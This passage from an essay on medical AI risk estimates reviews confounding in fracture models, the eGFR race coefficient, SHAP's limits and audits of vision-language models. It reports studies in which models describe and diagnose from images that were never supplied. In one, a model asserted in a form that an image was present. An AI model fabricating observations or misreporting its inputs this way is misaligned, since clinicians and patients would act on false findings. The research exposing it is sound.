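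Some lab values would be different if the patient did not have the disease, but others would not. Without a heart attack, the patient's troponin level would probably be normal. High cholesterol helps cause coronary disease, and that causal link is enough for Thomson, but the patient's cholesterol would be the same if their arteries were clear.

The same distinction applies to family history and genetic tests. For the 53-year-old with chest pain whose father had a heart attack at 49, shared genes or habits could explain both men's disease, but the father would have had his heart attack whether or not the son's arteries were narrow. A woman with a BRCA1 variant has carried it since conception and would carry it with or without a tumor. A mutation detected in DNA shed by a tumor, however, would be absent without the tumor. Huntington's disease is difficult to classify because its variant causes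 the disease so reliably that it is hard to imagine the patient having the variant but not the disease.

Thomson's account is too broad for this purpose. Even age may qualify as evidence about one patient, since arteries narrow over the years. Sensitivity separates age from the shadow, but it groups an inherited variant with age, although the variant is about as personal a fact as medicine records. That grouping seems right for a clinician, because the variant raises the probability of disease for every carrier alike, so she cannot use it to tell which carriers don't have the disease.

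Process variables, such as whether a test was ordered, show that sensitivity isn't enough by itself. A doctor orders a troponin test because of symptoms, and without the heart attack there might have been no symptoms and no order. The order can therefore be sensitive to the disease, but the doctor who placed it learns nothing new from it.

None of this is a reason to leave age out of a model. Enoch and colleagues consider which court system a parent would choose for a child, and they choose one that makes fewer mistakes over one that convicts only on sensitive evidence. A patient would presumably choose the more accurate diagnosis too. Enoch and colleagues also accept that people may act on statistics alone, though they deny that statistics alone give knowledge. Treating Patient C without an examination could be sensible if the treatment is safe and the test is expensive.

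### How much good models disagree about one person

If the 71% were a fact about A, good models should roughly agree on it. Barreñada and colleagues tested this for the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant, which helps doctors decide whether to refer a patient for specialized surgery. They set aside 100 patients from Leuven in Belgium and trained 59,400 models to estimate their risk. All the models used the same six inputs, including age, tumor size and the blood marker CA125. The models differed in statistical method, in how the researchers defined measurements and filled in missing values, in whether the training patients came from Leuven, Rome or Malmö, and in which patients the random sample included.

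The researchers then measured the spread of each patient's estimates, ignoring the most extreme 5%. They also counted how many models placed each patient on the opposite side of a 10% treatment threshold from most models.

| Average over the 100 patients | 400 training patients | 10,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Spread, when only the random sample differs | 22 points | 4 points |
| Spread, when everything differs | 46 points | 39 points |
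| Models that disagree with the majority, when only the sample differs | 6% | 1% |
| Models that disagree with the majority, when everything differs | 12% | 11% |

A larger sample nearly eliminates the disagreement between estimates that comes from random sampling, but barely reduces disagreement from other sources. A confidence interval normally reflects only the sampling part, so a narrow one can be very misleading about a single patient. Even with 10,000 training patients, the estimates for one of the 100 patients covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 1.

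These models' AUROCs averaged 0.93 but ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some models were badly calibrated, so part of the spread must come from the worse ones. The larger training sets were also synthetic, generated from the records of about 1,000 real patients. But the models all used the same six inputs, and the choice of inputs is where the reference class problem would have its most direct effect. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) recounts an earlier comparison in which Steyerberg and colleagues found that models with different inputs were about equally valid but agreed poorly on individual patients.

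If A's case were typical of the ovarian patients, another respectable model might give 50% or 85%. Barreñada and colleagues argue that good results across a population are still enough to justify using such a model, and that doctors should tell patients how uncertain the individual estimate is. In their view, doctor and patient can base a personalized decision on the estimate even though the estimate is never personalized.

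### The race coefficient in kidney function

Until recently, many American laboratory reports contained a group average that anyone could see. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, so a high level in the blood suggests that they are filtering poorly. Laboratories convert the level into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), in milliliters per minute for a standard body size. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, a widely used equation from 2009 was

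$$\text{eGFR}=141\times\left(\frac{\text{creatinine}}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209}\times 0.993^{\text{age}}\times 1.159\ \text{(if Black)}$$

The last factor was there because Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, a higher measured filtration rate than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex.

For two 60-year-old men with creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL, one Black and one white, the equation gives an eGFR of 20.8 for the Black man and 17.9 for the white man. In the United States, patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR is 20 or below, so only the white man would have qualified.

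An eGFR estimates a physical quantity, not a probability, but the race coefficient of 1.159 behaved much like a prior. It added 0.15 to the natural logarithm of every Black patient's result and, unlike creatinine, did not change with the state of the patient's kidneys. The equation also had a reference class problem, because a man with one Black and one white parent could get either of two results, and the equation did not specify which applied to him.

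In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a refitted equation without race. The new equation gives both men 19.2, so both qualify. It still relies on group averages for age and sex. It also fits one curve to patients of all races, which in effect places both men in a larger reference class, and its estimates tend to be a little low for Black patients and a little high for others. The task force also encouraged wider use of cystatin C, a second blood marker that depends less on muscle. Where it is available, that seems the better remedy, because it replaces an assumption about the group with another measurement of the patient.

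### A question a clinician can ask

A clinician can use an individual probability without first settling what one is. She can ask the narrower question of whether the model's output would change if this patient's findings were different.

Suppose she replaces the findings with uninformative ones and changes nothing else. A's probability falls from 71% to 20%, and B's from 71% to 2%. C has no findings to replace, so C's stays at 71%. These results depend on the replacement she chooses, but not on where anyone draws the line between prior and evidence or on which reference patients an attribution method uses. If she marks A's finding as absent instead of uninformative, A's probability falls to 12%.

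She also has to decide which inputs are findings, and she can base that choice on sensitivity. She should vary the inputs that would probably be different if the patient didn't have the disease, and hold age, ancestry and inherited variants fixed. She needs to check process variables separately.

A counterfactual explanation shows how the model's prediction would change if an input changed, not how the patient's disease would change. In the simulation by Carriero and colleagues, an insulin prescription was the strongest predictor of kidney disease, although insulin did not cause it. Diabetes caused both, and the model had no input for diabetes. Changing the prescription to "no" in the model's input would lower the predicted risk, but stopping the insulin would probably harm the patient.

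A clinician could run this test in seconds on a model that takes a short list of inputs. It is harder with a scan, because someone has to remove the shadow without changing any sign of the patient's age, sex or hospital.

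## How far diagnostic systems rely on population cues

Researchers can learn what a model relies on by choosing the test patients carefully, without altering any scans. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a model on 17,587 radiographs to detect hip fractures. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 on ordinary test patients. But patients with fractures tended to be older and thinner, they had more often had a recent fall, and hospitals handled them differently, so the model could have reached that score without finding any fracture lines.

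Badgeley and colleagues therefore built test sets in which the patients without fractures resembled those with them. If both groups are equally old, for example, signs of old age in the bones don't help a model distinguish them.

| What the two groups had in common | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
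| Patient variables and process variables, such as the scanner | 0.52 |

When the fracture and non-fracture cases were balanced on patient and hospital variables, the model did no better than chance (95% confidence interval for the AUROC, 0.46 to 0.58). It had mostly learned which patients tend to have fractures and how hospitals treat them, although nobody had given it this information separately. Other models that Badgeley and colleagues trained on the same radiographs identified the scanner perfectly and often detected whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUROC 0.79). Hospital process variables such as these predicted fractures better on their own than the image did (AUROC 0.89).

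They also simulated a clinician who knows the patient's age, weight and recent falls and adds this knowledge to the model's score, unaware that the score already reflects some of it. Patient A's clinician made the same mistake. The combined estimates reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from the image and the patient data together. This small difference in AUROC does not show how far the double counting distorted the probabilities.

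Not every fracture model depends so heavily on these cues. When Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a hip-fracture model by Gale and others, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to balance. Their own model may have depended more on the cues because it used images of only 299 by 299 pixels, and a fine fracture line can easily disappear at that resolution.

### Race in an X-ray

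Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to recognize patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The models' AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65, so these obvious explanations did not account for the models' performance. The signal was spread across the image. A ninth of a chest X-ray was usually enough to recognize race, and the models still beat chance on images of 4 by 4 pixels.

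*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for ultrasound of the heart. Models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos, even at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and their performance on race did not carry over well to other institutions. The race predictions seemed to rely on other characteristics that differed between the racial groups in the data.

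Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to identify race, so their results show only that the images contain information about it. A model trained to detect pneumonia might never use that information. If a developer suspects that it does, cropping the image will not remove the information, because it is spread across the whole picture.

### Taking the image away

An *intervention test* changes or removes one input, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the output changes. These tests are easiest to run on *vision-language models*, which take images and text and answer in text, because the tester can remove the image and keep the question. A model that relies on the image should then decline to answer, or at least do much worse.

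In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images without attaching any. On average, each model confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time, which the researchers call a *mirage*. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from nonexistent scans, skin photographs and heart tracings. It named diseases much more often than it called the image normal, and its common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

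The models also did surprisingly well without images on benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. On a set of 2,000 medical questions with five possible answers, GPT-5.1 got 65.5% right with the images and about 44% without them. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when Asadi and colleagues removed the images. Some of this accuracy is legitimate, since a question may also describe the case, and a doctor could rule out some answers from that description too.

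Asadi and colleagues' most extreme result came from a small model that cannot process images. They trained it on the public questions from ReXVQA, a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, the model ranked first, ahead of every leading vision-language model, and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It had learned patterns in the wording of the questions and answers. In effect, it had an excellent prior for a population of exam questions, which would be no use in a clinic.

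This means that a high score cannot prove that a model used the images. It does not mean that the leading models ignore them, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that they do. Developers have tried to screen out questions that don't require the image by asking a model to guess without it and dropping the questions it gets right. But GPT-5.1 did worse on most types of question when the prompt said that the image was missing than when it didn't, so this check will miss many questions that a model can answer without the image.

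Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter, which drops every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image and without being told to guess. It removed about three-quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. On a microscopy benchmark, filtering lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 61.5% to 15.4%. Random guessing among five answers would give 20%, so the remaining questions seem to be ones whose wording misleads the models. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare those models with each other.

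### A diagnosis from age, sex and race

If a model has no image, its output about the patient's disease can rest only on a prior or on something less reliable. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) tested whether that prior depends on who the patient is.

Vohra tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. He told the models that each prompt came with one image, though none did, and asked for a description and a final diagnosis of "my" chest X-ray, brain MRI or skin mole. Most prompts also included a sentence describing the patient, such as "I am a 65-year-old white man." Two ages (32 and 65), two sexes and three descriptions of race (white, Black and brown) made 12 combinations, and a version with no description made 13. Vohra ran each version 100 times for every model and image type, for a total of 3 × 3 × 13 × 100 = 11,700 calls. The models had to fill in a form, but they could leave the diagnosis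 blank.

The table gives the most common diagnosis for some of the descriptions, and the share of the 100 responses that named it.

| Missing image | Patient | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin mole | No description | None | Benign mole, 16% | Benign mole, 2% |
| Skin mole | White man, 65 | Melanoma, 94% | Melanoma, 40% | None |
| Skin mole | White woman, 65 | Melanoma, 5% | Melanoma, 30% | Benign mole, 1% |
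| Skin mole | Black man, 65 | None | Seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth), 58% | None |
| Chest X-ray | No description | None | Pneumonia, 7% | Normal, 6% |
| Chest X-ray | Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 43% | Sarcoidosis, 77% | None |
| Chest X-ray | Black woman, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 13% | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Sarcoidosis, 3% |
| Chest X-ray | White man, 65 | None | Chronic lung disease, 41% | Normal, 1% |

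Claude Opus 4.7 refused to diagnose in most situations, including every brain MRI and every prompt with no description of the patient. But when a 65-year-old white man asked about a skin mole, it named melanoma in 94 of 100 responses. For young Black patients with a chest X-ray, it sometimes named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. One of these diagnoses read "Sarcoidosis (suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern)", although there was no pattern to see.

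GPT-5.4 gave some diagnoses for every combination of patient and image. For brain MRIs, age mattered most. When the model named a disease, it named multiple sclerosis for 77% of the young women and meningioma, a usually benign tumor, for 98% of the older women. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always declined to give a diagnosis.

Vohra then changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion" in the 65-year-old white man's question, and Claude refused all 100 times. For GPT-5.4 and a 65-year-old brown woman, the same change only raised the share of responses that named seborrheic keratosis from 62% to 65%. He tested one combination for each model and did not test Gemini, which had given almost no skin diagnoses. Still, a hospital that had checked Claude only with the word "lesion" would have concluded that it was safe.

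The direction of these answers has some basis in actual disease rates, since melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans. Vohra points out that a model that had absorbed prejudice from its training text would look the same from outside as one that had learned the correct disease rates, so his experiment cannot distinguish between them.

Even correct population rates would not justify naming melanoma in 94% of responses. Most moles are harmless, even in older white men, so a program with an accurate prior would rarely rate melanoma the most likely diagnosis. The 94% is not a probability that Claude assigned to melanoma, and a program that always names the diagnosis it rates highest could change its answer completely when a probability moves from 49% to 51%. The effect of changing the word also suggests that Claude was not using a stable estimate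 of how common melanoma is, since the man's risk does not depend on what he calls the spot.

In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. A clinician who read the reasoning would probably notice, but hospital software that copied only the diagnosis field into the patient's record would omit that warning. In all 100 responses for this man, Claude also entered in a separate field of the form that an image was present.

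In normal use the models receive an image, but it can be missing if a file fails to load or one program forwards the patient's description to another without the scan. Vohra's prompts also stated that an image was present, which may have made the models more likely to answer. The experiment shows that these models can produce a diagnosis from group membership alone, but not how much group membership affects the diagnosis when they also have a scan.

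### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

To test whether a system uses what a patient's image shows, researchers have to leave an image in place and change its content. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They tested eight *open-weight* systems, which anyone can download and run: five vision-language models, two language models that received only the question, and one simpler classifier that received only the image.

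The 2,548 yes-or-no questions came from three sources. In 452 of them, a radiologist had marked the finding on the X-ray, and the correct answer was always Yes. Another 1,400 asked about findings that were present in 650 cases and absent in 750. The remaining 696 quoted a sentence from a report and asked whether it described the X-ray. For each question about a finding, the audit then went as follows:

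1. Ask the question with the original X-ray, and keep the cases that the system answers correctly.
2. Ask it again with another patient's X-ray that has the same label, such as "fluid around the lung present". The correct answer stays the same.
3. Ask it with another patient's X-ray that has the opposite label. The correct answer is now the opposite one.
4. Where a radiologist has marked the finding, cover that area with a black rectangle, and separately cover an area of the same size elsewhere.
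5. Remove the X-ray, or replace it with random noise or a photograph of a cat.

Steps 2 and 3 give the audit's two main rates. The *unrelated-image answer rate* is the share of correct answers that stay the same when the new X-ray has the same label. The *opposite-label flip rate* is the share of correct answers that change when the new X-ray has the opposite label. A perfect reader would score 100% on both if the labels were right.

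A system that changed its answers at random might also have a high flip rate, so Lotfinia and colleagues subtract the changes that occur when the label stays the same:

$$\text{premium}=\text{flip rate}-(100-\text{unrelated-image answer rate})$$

Gemma-4-26B changed 53.6% of its correct answers when the label changed and 22.3% when it didn't, a difference of about 31 percentage points. For a system that gives the same answer to every image, the difference would be zero, however accurate its guesses are.

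| System | Accuracy on all questions | Unrelated-image answer rate | Opposite-label flip rate | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
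| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 40.7% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Image classifier (no question) | 72.2% (findings only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, received the X-rays and answered Yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed, so it was not responding to the finding. The other three vision-language models and the image classifier used the image, but when the correct answer reversed, they kept roughly half of their previously correct answers.

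Their performance also varied by finding. All four changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and on consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). On atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed only 2% to 6%. A hospital that looked only at the average would miss that those three hardly used the image for atelectasis.

The swap replaces the whole patient, and Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacements only on the label, so the new X-ray may differ in age, sex, medical devices and type of scanner as well as in the finding. A model that recognized sick patients by the tubes in their chests could pass this test, as the hip-fracture model might have done by recognizing the scanner. The premium therefore probably overstates how much a system uses the finding itself. When Lotfinia and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three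 X-rays had the same view of the chest, the image-using systems still had premiums of 16 to 34 points.

### What accuracy hides

The text-only model's 55.3% was higher than the scores of two models that had the X-rays. It said Yes to 92.6% of the questions about findings. This gave it 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, which was better than Gemma-4-26B, though answering Yes every time would have scored 100%. (The 55.3% also leaves out questions that the model declined. If those count as wrong, its accuracy is 49.8%.)

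Lotfinia and colleagues then looked only at the 1,976 questions that need the image, and averaged accuracy on those whose answer is Yes with accuracy on those whose answer is No. A system that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure. Gemma-4-26B, the best vision-language model, scored 63.4% and the text-only model scored 53.0%, so the X-ray added about ten points.

Radiologists answered some of the same questions. On 200 cases, half with the finding and half without, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. On another 80 cases, all of which had the finding, three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%, while LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% because it answered Yes every time. Seen alone, the second comparison might make a system that ignores the X-ray look more accurate than a radiologist.

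If specialists disagree with the labels in 14% to 18% of cases, as the radiologists did, even a very good system would not reach 100% on a swap test. But that much disagreement is far too little to explain a flip rate of about 50%.

Removing the X-ray was less informative than swapping it. With noise or the cat photograph in its place, the three vision-language models that use the image answered No whenever they answered a question about a finding. (Gemma-4-26B usually declined to answer when shown the cat, explaining that there was no chest.) Their accuracy therefore depended only on how many of the correct answers were No, and a benchmark with more healthy patients would make the same models look less dependent on the image. This is a reason for caution about the 70–80% that Asadi and colleagues report, since a model's behavior without an image does not show how it behaves with one.

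Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of the same behavior when an image was present. They labeled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could pick out these responses 72–75% of the time on radiology questions, where chance was 50%. The researchers hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage, one where the model answers from the text alone and one where it builds an internal picture of something that isn't there. Their label is only a proxy, because a model may also give the same answer twice when the image confirms what the text suggested.

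### Covering the finding

Step 4 of the audit comes closer to the question a clinician would ask about Patient A, because it covers the finding and leaves the rest of the image visible. When Lotfinia and colleagues covered the area a radiologist had marked, MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 33.5% of its correct answers, Gemma-4-26B 29.8% and Qwen3-VL-32B 17.5%. The image classifier changed only 6.3%, although it had done best on the swaps. Covering a rectangle of the same size in a far corner changed 1% to 10% of the answers.

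A system that keeps its answer when someone covers the finding may be using a population cue, or it may be using legitimate evidence outside the rectangle. When two radiologists looked at some of the same covered X-rays, one changed 38% of his correct answers and the other changed only 13%. Lotfinia and colleagues had told them to judge from the rest of the image when the rectangle hid the relevant part, and many diseases leave signs in more than one place. The marked areas were also often inaccurate. Of 120 that two radiologists checked, one considered 58 accurate and the other 47.

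A model's confidence does not help to distinguish these cases. Qwen3-VL-32B's average confidence was 93.5% for correct answers that stayed the same when the rectangle was added and 82.3% for those that changed. The other image-using systems showed the same pattern. This is partly expected, because a less confident answer is easier to reverse. But a clinician who treated high confidence as a sign that the model had relied on the marked finding would conclude the opposite of what these results show.

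All of this evidence comes from research models and benchmarks. The audit found the same three types of behavior on a second collection of X-rays, so the results are not limited to one hospital. But a product that a regulator has authorized for one task, such as finding wrist fractures, may behave differently from a general model that answers questions about any X-ray. Badgeley and colleagues cite a US Food and Drug Administration letter on OsteoDetect, a fracture-detection product, according to which readers' AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 when they used it. This is evidence that the product helps, but the improvement by itself doesn't show whether the software responds to the fracture or to something that tends to accompany it. A hospital could run a swap test on such a product without access to its code if it had enough reliably labeled X-rays.

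### Training models to look, and to decline

Developers can also use the swap during training. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, first tested four existing models by replacing each image with a very similar one that had a different correct answer. This lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. Part of the difference may arise because the models were less accurate on medical images to begin with, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

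Zafar and colleagues then trained a model called CORAL with a reward for correct answers and an additional reward for changing its answer when they swapped the image. Accuracy on 400 medical questions rose from 56.5% to 63.3%. The share of questions that the model got wrong with the real image but right with a scrambled one fell from 14% to 6%. But CORAL gave the same answer to the real and the scrambled image 70% of the time, up from 52% before training, even though the additional reward was meant to make this less common. Zafar and colleagues also report some overlap between the sources of the training and test questions.

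Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a mathematical reason why ordinary training does so little to make a model look. Training reduces an average penalty L, the same logarithmic penalty that makes a classifier's score absorb the base rate. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. The best model that ignores the image then does worse than the best model that uses it by exactly

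$$L_{\text{ignores image}}-L_{\text{uses image}}=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

where I is the amount of information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose that the image always settles the answer, so that the better model's penalty is zero. If half of the answers to a question are Yes, ignoring the image costs a penalty of 0.69 per case. If 95% are Yes, it costs only 0.20. Training then has much less to gain from teaching the model to look, and a model that simply learned the base rate is already close to the best possible score.

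Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues first trained part of the model to match each question to its own image. They then showed the model every training question four times: with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from a different field. For the last three, the correct response was to decline to answer. The questions came from ten fields, including chest X-rays, pathology, documents and video.

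The training was tested on ten vision-language models, some of them more than once, for 15 runs in all. When the image was blank or wrong, the models answered as if it were valid in 45% to 88% of cases before training and in 3% to 18% afterward. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, show where the remaining errors were.

| Image | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Answers anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
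| Wrong image from a different field | Answers anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image from the same field | Answers anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Declines | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Another AI model judged the responses and, compared with human labels, counted too many as mirages, so the true rates are probably lower. The improvement depended on training with blank and wrong images. When Ahmed and colleagues instead trained the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images, it still answered 77% of questions about blank or wrong images.

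However, the model now declines some questions it should answer. It rejected between 3.5% and 25% of the correct images across the four runs. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9%, but the model rejected 44% of the correct images, enough that a radiologist would soon stop using it.

Models still have the most trouble detecting a wrong image when it comes from the same field as the right one, and chest X-rays were among the worst cases. This is also the most likely mistake in a hospital, where one patient's X-ray can end up in another's record. Sometimes no model could detect it from the image. If the question is whether there is fluid around the lung, a model can answer it from another patient's X-ray, but the answer will be about the wrong person.

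Training of this kind deals with missing or irrelevant evidence, so it would stop a model from diagnosing Patient A from a blank image. It would not make the model decline when A's own scan is there, and most of the model's 71% could still come from statistics about A's group.

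## Whether explanation methods report what the model used

If most of Patient A's 71% comes from statistics about A's group, a faithful explanation should show that. Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something, such as an input or the model's weights, and checking whether the explanation changes to match. Explanations fail these tests for several reasons, some of which a clinician can work around.

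### Age and bone density

Older women tend to have thinner bones. Suppose a patient's age is two standard deviations above average and her bone density is two below. Three fracture models could then give her the same risk.

| What the model adds to the log odds | Age's contribution | Bone density's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 per standard deviation of lost bone density | 0 | +1.6 |
| 0.8 per standard deviation of age | +1.6 | 0 |
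| 0.4 for each | +0.8 | +0.8 |

If age and bone density moved together perfectly in the training data, the three models would fit it equally well, and the developer could end up with any of them by chance. SHAP describes each of them correctly. Like the loan models that Rudin and colleagues compared, models can be equally accurate and still rely on the same input to different degrees.

Two published fracture models rank age and bone density differently. *Osteoporotic fractures prediction in Chinese postmenopausal women* ranks bone density first and age third, with average contributions of 0.050 and 0.042. *An explainable machine learning model for predicting osteoporotic fragility fractures* ranks age first, although its model also had bone density scores. The studies had different patients and inputs, so correlation between inputs is only one possible reason for the difference. But the first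 model also had an input for "menopause years", which presumably rises with age and has a separate contribution of 0.022. If age and menopause years usually shift a patient's predicted risk in the same direction, together they contribute more than bone density in that model too.

Splitting credit between related inputs can hide an important factor. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* warns that SHAP may divide credit arbitrarily between creatinine and eGFR, which laboratories calculate from creatinine. If kidney function contributes 1.0 in total, each input might get 0.5 and be left out of a display that shows only the top few features.

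SHAP averages over every order in which the inputs can enter, which spreads credit among correlated inputs. Some researchers believe the same averaging makes SHAP immune to this problem, and *Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States* calls its ranking of risk factors "invulnerable" to correlation for that reason.

### Credit for an input the model never reads

SHAP can fill in absent inputs by averaging over all other patients (the *marginal* version) or only over those who share the inputs already present (the *conditional* version).

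The first model in the table uses only bone density, so the marginal version gives age a contribution of zero. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that it does this for any input the model doesn't use. The conditional version also takes into account the correlation between age and bone loss. If that correlation is 0.5, the patient's age alone suggests that her bone density is one standard deviation below average, which adds 0.8 to the model's expected output. If age enters first, it gets 0.8 and bone density gets the other 0.8. If bone density enters first, it gets all 1.6. Averaging the two orders gives +0.4 for age and +1.2 for bone density, so a quarter of the credit goes to an input the model doesn't use.

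The marginal version, by contrast, may combine a 30-year-old's age with an 85-year-old's bones, and a model that has never seen such a patient could return almost anything. This can exaggerate the importance of correlated inputs, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), which also reports that recent releases of widely used SHAP software default to the marginal version. According to *DynSHAP* (2026), the marginal version estimates what the model would predict if someone changed an input to a given value, while the conditional version estimates what it would predict for a realistic patient with that value.

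A clinician who wants to avoid counting age twice needs the answer to the first question. If the model uses only bone density, it leaves out the other effects of age, such as a higher risk of falls, and she may be right to raise its estimate for an older patient. The conditional "+0.4" would suggest that the model had already raised it. Few displays are labelled with the version they show.

### Why a contribution does not predict a change

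Clinicians also tend to read a positive contribution as "a higher value would raise the risk". Four models that use a single blood marker show why this can be wrong. The patient's value is 5 and the reference patient's is 1. Because the marker is the only input, its contribution is the difference between the two patients' log odds.

| How the log odds depend on the marker | At 1 | At 3 | At 5 | At 6 | Contribution for the patient | Effect of a rise from 5 to 6 |
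|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1.5 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Rise, then plateau | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Rise, then fall | −1 | +2 | +1 | +0.5 | +2 | −0.5 |
| Fall, then rise | +1 | −1 | +1 | +2 | 0 | +1 |

The marker has the same contribution in the first three models, though a higher value would raise the risk in one, lower it in another and have no effect in the third. In the last model, its contribution is zero, yet the output is more sensitive to the marker than in any of the others. The last model's relationship between marker and risk is common in medicine, where very low and very high values of the same substance can both be dangerous.

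Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this result. Their theorem has four conditions:

1. The method is *complete*. The contributions add up to the difference between the patient's output and the average output for the reference patients.
2. The method is *linear*. If the model simply adds up a separate curve for each input, an input's contribution depends only on its own curve.
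3. The input can take more than a few values, and some reference patients lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
4. The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the patient and to follow a simple bent line elsewhere.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the first two conditions, and neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the fourth.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as the input increases near this patient's value. She sees only the contribution and follows some rule for reading it, such as "positive means rising". Bilodeau and colleagues score the rule like a diagnostic test. Its sensitivity is how reliably it recognizes a rising model, its specificity is how reliably it recognizes a falling one, and both refer to the least favorable model of each kind. Whatever the rule,

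$$\text{sensitivity}\le 1-\text{specificity}$$

The likelihood ratio she can count on, sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, is therefore at most 1, and a finding with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the table. SHAP compares the patient with reference patients who may be very different, and a model's output can rise or fall anywhere between them. Those changes can produce any contribution without affecting how the model behaves near the patient.

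Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a few reasonable conditions at once. SHAP satisfies both of the conditions that the theorem places on the method.

### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem is about what a user can be sure of when she knows nothing more about the model, so it does not establish that SHAP misleads people half the time in practice. To test the methods in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, none of them about patients, and changed one input at a time to see how the output responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method performed at about chance.

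SHAP still has several uses. Its contributions correctly divide up the difference between the model's prediction for a patient and the reference prediction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that, for a linear model, a contribution is the input's coefficient multiplied by the input's distance from its average, so anyone who knows that distance can work out how changing the input would change the prediction. A developer can also use SHAP to choose which inputs to test first.

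Patient A's explanation also holds, because the group and the finding are yes-or-no inputs whose effects add up in log odds. Moving A to the 2% group lowers the log odds by 2.51, exactly the amount SHAP assigns to the group. If the software works in probabilities instead, the two amounts no longer match. SHAP then assigns the group about 36 percentage points, but moving A to the 2% group lowers the probability by 54 points, from 71% to 17%.

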